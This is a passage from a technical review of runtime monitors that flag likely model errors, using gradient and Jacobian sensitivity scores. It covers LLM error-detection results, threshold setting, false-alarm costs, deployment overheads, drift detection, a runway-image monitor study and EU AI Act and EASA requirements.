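Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, train a detector on the directions of weight gradients:

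1. Attach a fixed reply to the question, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", in place of the model's own answer.
2. Compute the loss on that reply and its gradient with respect to one weight matrix in each layer.
3. Measure the cosine between each layer's gradient and the average gradient for earlier questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer.
4. Feed the cosines to a small network trained to predict which of the three will happen.

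The score doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the method can give a warning before the model has written anything. But if the model answers the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, both answers get the same score. The method therefore detects questions that the model tends to get wrong.

These are AUROCs on TriviaQA for five of the eleven models:

| Score | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Falcon3-10B | Gemma-3-12B | SmolLM3-3B |
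|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The paper reports that Grad Detect beats confidence-based scores by 3 to 8 percentage points of accuracy, which matches its detailed results, where the lead over MSP is 4.6 to 7.2 points. The paper also claims a lead of 10 to 12 points over semantic entropy, but its detailed results show a lead of only 3 to 6.

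The comparison with MSP and semantic entropy isn't quite fair, since Grad Detect learns from labelled answers and they don't. The hidden-state classifier also learns from labels, and Grad Detect beats it by about 0.10, but that baseline may be weak. It did worse than plain MSP here, while Ostmeier and colleagues got 0.858 from a hidden-state classifier on TriviaQA, though with a different model and different labels.

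Kamat and colleagues say that the last five layers hold over 97% of the useful signal, but the first five do almost as well. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 76.2% with all layers, 75.1% with the last five and 74.0% with the first five. So the signal is spread throughout the network, and the reason to use only the last layers is to save time. On that model, a standard forward pass took 45 milliseconds, the full method took 92, and the version using only the last layers took 68.

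### Long answers, agents and closed models

Most of these tests use questions with short factual answers. EPGS needs a name to focus on, so it doesn't suit code or abstract arguments. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) describes a method for longer text, which is also the closest of these methods to an input Jacobian. It adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the question and the whole response, then runs the model once more to measure how much each token's log-probability changes. According to the paper, a sensitive token may simply depend strongly on what came before it. For example, a number copied correctly from the question should be sensitive to the question.

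Long answers are also harder to grade. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses a language model to label them. Kamat and colleagues use one even for short answers. They checked 500 of its labels by hand and found near-perfect agreement, so such labels seem reliable at least for short answers with a known reference.

Agents raise a further difficulty because they carry out tasks in many steps, while most existing methods cover only a single answer, as *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) counts a task as successful only if every step is, which fits tasks where mistakes can't be repaired later. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, would then complete only 36% of 50-step tasks. A warning would ideally come early, but *Last Step Matters* (2026), which used token probabilities and similar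 scores, concludes that uncertainty in the early steps of a long task can't predict failure. None of the four derivative methods has results for agents, so it isn't known whether they would do better.

Model size is less of an obstacle for methods that use only the forward pass. *PARALLAX* (2026) extracted hidden states from 70B models on a single graphics processor by storing the weights in 4 bits, and HeadEntropy has results for models up to 32B. The two weight-gradient methods have results only up to 14B and 12B, far below the largest models in use. Kamat and colleagues also leave open whether their method would work on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

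None of the four methods is available to customers who reach a closed model through a web service, because they can't compute its gradients or read its hidden states and attention weights. *Last Step Matters* needed only the full token probabilities, but still had to leave closed models out. Customers can still sample several answers or paraphrase the question, though they pay for each extra run. The company that runs the model could compute any of these scores itself.

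## Could such a check run inside a deployed system?

A runtime monitor built on a Jacobian score would take these steps for each input:

1. Run the model, then compute the score from gradients or from a few extra runs on altered copies of the input.
2. Compare the score with a threshold set in advance.
3. Accept the prediction if the score is below the threshold. Otherwise, send the case to a person or switch to a fallback, such as a slower method or a safe default action.
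4. Store the score, so that someone can see later whether scores have changed over time.

Step 1 has to finish before the prediction is due. Step 2 works only if new scores are on the same scale as those used to set the threshold, which requires the same model version, input units and choice between logits and probabilities.

Step 3 needs a fallback that does better than the model on the flagged inputs. The MRI check that Bhutto and colleagues proposed has one, because hospitals can reconstruct a scan in other ways. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

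### When most alarms are false

Suppose a model handles 1,000,000 inputs and gets 1% of them wrong. A monitor detects 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct predictions.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Model right | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |

Only 8,000 of the 57,500 alarms are correct, or about 14%. If the model's error rate were 5%, 46% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, so this figure depends on the model as much as on the monitor. At a 1% error rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of the alarms to be correct. The lowest false-alarm rate in Yan and Weng's main comparison was 14%, although that was at a higher detection rate of 95%.

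A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Here, the error rate among accepted predictions falls from 1% to 0.21%. The overall benefit then depends on how well the fallback handles the 57,500 flagged inputs. If it gets 5% of them wrong, the whole system makes 4,875 errors, about half as many as before. If it gets 15% wrong, the system makes 10,625 errors, which is worse than having no monitor. The break-even point is 14%, the model's error rate on the flagged inputs. A Jacobian score tends to flag inputs near a decision boundary, and many of these are ambiguous, so the fallback may also do poorly on them.

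If the fallback is a person who spends one minute on each case, reviewing the alarms takes 958 hours. A reviewer who finds that six out of seven alarms are false may also start to dismiss them without looking closely. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that putting a human in the loop isn't enough by itself.

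### Choosing the threshold

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to label a sample of past inputs, compute their scores and see how many errors and false alarms each possible threshold would give. This takes many labels because errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, someone has to label 10,000 inputs to find about 100 errors, and a detection rate of 80% measured on those errors still has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

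A conformal threshold turns such a sample into a guarantee. To miss at most a share $\beta$ of errors:

1. Collect $n$ past inputs that the model got wrong, and sort them by score.
2. Set the threshold at the score in position $(n+1)\beta$ from the bottom, rounded down.
3. Raise an alarm for any new input that scores at or above the threshold.

With 100 known errors and a target miss rate of $\beta = 0.2$, the threshold is the 20th-lowest score. If a new error comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores, so the probability that it falls below the threshold and is missed is at most 20/101. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 known errors, or about 1,900 labelled inputs at an error rate of 1%. The guarantee is an average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold with a higher miss rate.

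The same procedure can limit the total number of alarms, and this version needs no labels. An operator with enough staff to review 5% of cases would sort the scores of all past inputs and set the threshold so that about the top 5% trigger an alarm. Kalita and Singh's no-flip rule also needs no labels, but it controls how often predictions flip rather than how often they are wrong.

Both kinds of threshold depend on new inputs resembling the old ones. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces smoother images, all the scores may fall, and the check will then miss errors it used to flag. A noisier scanner could have the opposite effect. Kalita and Singh warn that their threshold may be too low after such a shift.

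Updating the model can cause a more abrupt change, because retraining can shrink the Jacobian norm by a large factor without affecting accuracy. The operator therefore has to set a new threshold after every update, and will not have a reliable one until enough new labels are available.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how well thresholds work when the operator doesn't know what will go wrong. They combined six image classifiers with four warning scores, including MSP and the Mahalanobis distance but no Jacobian score. They then exposed each combination to nine threats, such as blur, pictures of unknown classes and deliberate attacks. For each threat, they chose the threshold on four different sets of images:

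- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the coming threat
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats
- all of these together

Thresholds worked best when the researchers chose them using ordinary images and examples of the threat the system would later face. Examples of the other eight threats were a poor substitute. When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend using only ordinary images. In one case they examined closely, the mixture of threats spread out the scores of both right and wrong predictions, making the threshold too low or too high depending on the rule used to choose it.

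The rule for setting the threshold also matters. Dang and colleagues first used the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right. In 116 of 864 runs, the threshold rejected every input. This can happen when the sample contains many errors. If 60% of its predictions are wrong, rejecting everything catches all the errors and makes 60% of the alarms right, for an F1 score of 0.75. The team got better results with the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted. That mean is zero if the monitor rejects everything.

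Neither rule accounts for what errors and reviews cost. If a missed error costs 50 times as much as a review, and reviewers always find the right answer, it makes sense to review every input with more than a 2% chance of error. To apply this threshold, an operator needs to know how the chance of error changes with the score, which again requires labelled examples.

### Computing the score on deployed hardware

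Deployed models often can't compute gradients, though research code usually can. The backward pass that computes them needs intermediate results that the software normally discards after use, so it takes more memory than a prediction alone. Many operators also compile their models into a fixed sequence of fast operations, which usually leaves out the backward pass. Others quantize their models, rounding the weights and intermediate results to a format such as 8-bit integers, which makes the exact gradient zero almost everywhere.

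A system that runs an 8-bit model could keep a second copy in full precision and compute the gradients on that. For ResNet-50, the copy takes up about 102 megabytes, compared with 26 for the 8-bit version. But the gradients would then describe the copy rather than the deployed model, and the two are most likely to disagree near a decision boundary, where the warning matters most.

Finite differences avoid this problem because they use forward passes through the deployed model, which the compiled software already runs quickly. The step only has to be large enough that rounding doesn't erase it.

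Of the measured overheads given earlier, the lowest is for Kamat and colleagues' gradient method, which takes about twice as long as a plain prediction, and the highest is for Kalita and Singh's six edits, which take 8 to 15 times the computation. A gradient method could slow a compiled model by a larger factor, because compiling speeds up the prediction but not a backward pass that runs separately in ordinary code.

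An operator can reduce the average computation per input by checking the model's confidence first. If a sensitivity score takes 20 extra runs, computing it only for the 10% of inputs with the smallest margins lowers the average from 21 runs per input to 3. The monitor then doesn't compute sensitivity for confident errors, but sensitivity is bad at finding these anyway.

This design doesn't shorten the longest delay, since an input that gets the second check still needs all 21 runs. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each one. If each run of the model takes 5 milliseconds, 21 runs in a row take 105 milliseconds, so the system would have to do them in parallel or use a score that needs fewer runs.

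Another option is to do most of the work before deployment. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe a way to do this:

1. Group labelled examples into clusters that each contain only one label.
2. Use a formal verification tool to find a radius around the centre of each cluster within which the network provably gives the same label.
3. Store the centres and radii as "safe regions".

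They suggest using these regions as guards while the system runs. The guard would only have to measure the distance from a new input to the stored centres, which takes little computation and no gradients. It would probably work best for models with few inputs. In image models, the radii that current methods can certify are so small that most new images would fall outside every region, and the guard would flag nearly everything.

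### Watching for gradual change

A monitor can also track the scores over weeks or months to detect drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in how well the model handles them. Unlike an alarm meant to stop individual bad predictions, drift detection doesn't need a score for every input. Scoring a random 1,000 out of 1,000,000 inputs, at 20 extra runs each, adds only 2% to the total computation.

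The signal can be weak, though. In the example with 57,500 alarms, the monitor flags 5.75% of inputs. If the model's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, that share rises only to 6.5%. In a sample of 1,000, the share varies by about 0.7 percentage points through chance, so the rise would be hard to notice. A sample of 10,000 reduces this variation to about 0.2 points, which is small enough to detect the rise.

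A higher alarm rate also doesn't show that the model is making more errors. A new camera that makes images slightly noisier could raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 5.8%, and the monitor would then flag 6.5% of inputs even if the model made no more errors than before. The operator could distinguish more errors from more false alarms by reviewing the flagged cases. About 25% of the flagged predictions would be wrong if errors had doubled, compared with 12% if only false alarms had increased. The operator should also check some accepted predictions, because drift may cause errors that the monitor doesn't flag.

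Little evidence exists on whether a Jacobian score detects drift well. Novak and colleagues linked the average norm to test performance, but they compared different networks on the same kind of data and did not follow one network as its data changed. Kalita and Singh cite studies in which a model's average confidence, or the agreement between several models, predicted accuracy on new unlabelled data. Average confidence needs no extra runs, so a Jacobian score would have to predict accuracy better to be worth computing for this purpose.

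### Counting the errors a monitor prevents

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should be judged by how well it stops wrong predictions, since that is its purpose. Many studies instead measure how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, but a model can be right on some of those and wrong on some familiar ones. In one example, doubling the brightness of CIFAR-10 images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that correctly flagged all these images as unfamiliar would reject four correct predictions for every wrong one.

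They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs by giving it the true answer for each image. In more than half of the 18 tests with unknown classes, it still missed over 7% of the model's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more in the tests with altered or attacked images. Six real monitors ranked differently at detecting unfamiliar images than at detecting errors. A Jacobian score could therefore do badly on an out-of-distribution benchmark and still be useful, or the reverse.

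Dario and colleagues applied this principle to a system that finds the runway in pictures taken by a landing aircraft. They used three measures, each a share of all images:

- Safety gain is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- Residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- Availability cost is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects.

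Researchers tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic runway images that the model had not seen in training. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. The second checks whether the image has unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. The third checks whether the network's internal values for a detected runway are within the range seen for correct detections in training. A Jacobian score would belong with the third, since it also depends on how the model processes the image.

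The figures below follow from the paper's results. The model counts as wrong on an image if it misses the runway, marks something else or places the box too inaccurately.

| Monitors | Images rejected | Share of rejected images that the model got wrong | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
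| Internal values | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| Position and internal values | 27.7% | 27% | 17.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors catch about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that they complement each other. But the monitors also reject 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would catch 41% of the errors. The first two monitors were barely better than random rejection on this test. Adding the image-property check to them led to many more rejected images without lowering the error rate on the rest. The position check may still be worth having, because nobody has shown that the system is safe outside its intended range.

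The model was still right on 68% of images corrupted with mild noise, but the image-property monitor rejected almost all of the images. With stronger noise, the model was wrong on 60% of images overall but on only 20% of those the internal-value monitor rejected, which is much worse than random rejection. This is probably because the monitor examines detected runways, so it has nothing to examine when noise stops the model from detecting one. A Jacobian score for the position of the detected runway would have the same problem.

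Dario and colleagues say that their monitors reject too many correct predictions for use in safety-critical systems. Their measures also treat every image separately. During a landing, one rejected image among many may matter little, but ten seconds of continuous rejections might force the pilot to abandon the approach. No similar comparison includes a Jacobian score in this setting. Kalita and Singh cite a benchmark of confidence scores on shifted medical images in which no score was best throughout.

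### What the rules require

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires systems classified as high-risk to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A monitor with a fallback would fit that description, but the article doesn't require one. It also calls for measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It doesn't mention the Jacobian, Lipschitz constants or any other measure of local sensitivity, and leaves it to the European Commission to encourage suitable benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness.

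These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help providers comply were late. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices

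Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Article 72 separately requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs after it goes on sale, for as long as it is in use, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online. Tracking sensitivity scores to detect drift could contribute to this, but the scores alone would hardly be enough because the duty concerns actual performance. A commentary titled *Article 72* gives 2 September 2027 as the deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans.

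Aviation has its own rules, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires future EU aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA proposed detailed specifications for this in NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025. It also published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in March 2024 and proposed a third in June 2026.

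In its September 2026 summary of this work, EASA calls for robustness testing before approval and asks how operators will detect data drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour afterwards. The summary doesn't name a measure of local sensitivity either. *CoDANN II*, an earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean, has sections on runtime monitoring, out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimation.

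A provider could include a Jacobian monitor in the evidence it gives a regulator, but it would have to show that the monitor works. There is little operational experience with such monitors. Bhutto and colleagues' MRI check and Grese and Pasareanu's safe regions are both proposals, and neither work reports routine use.
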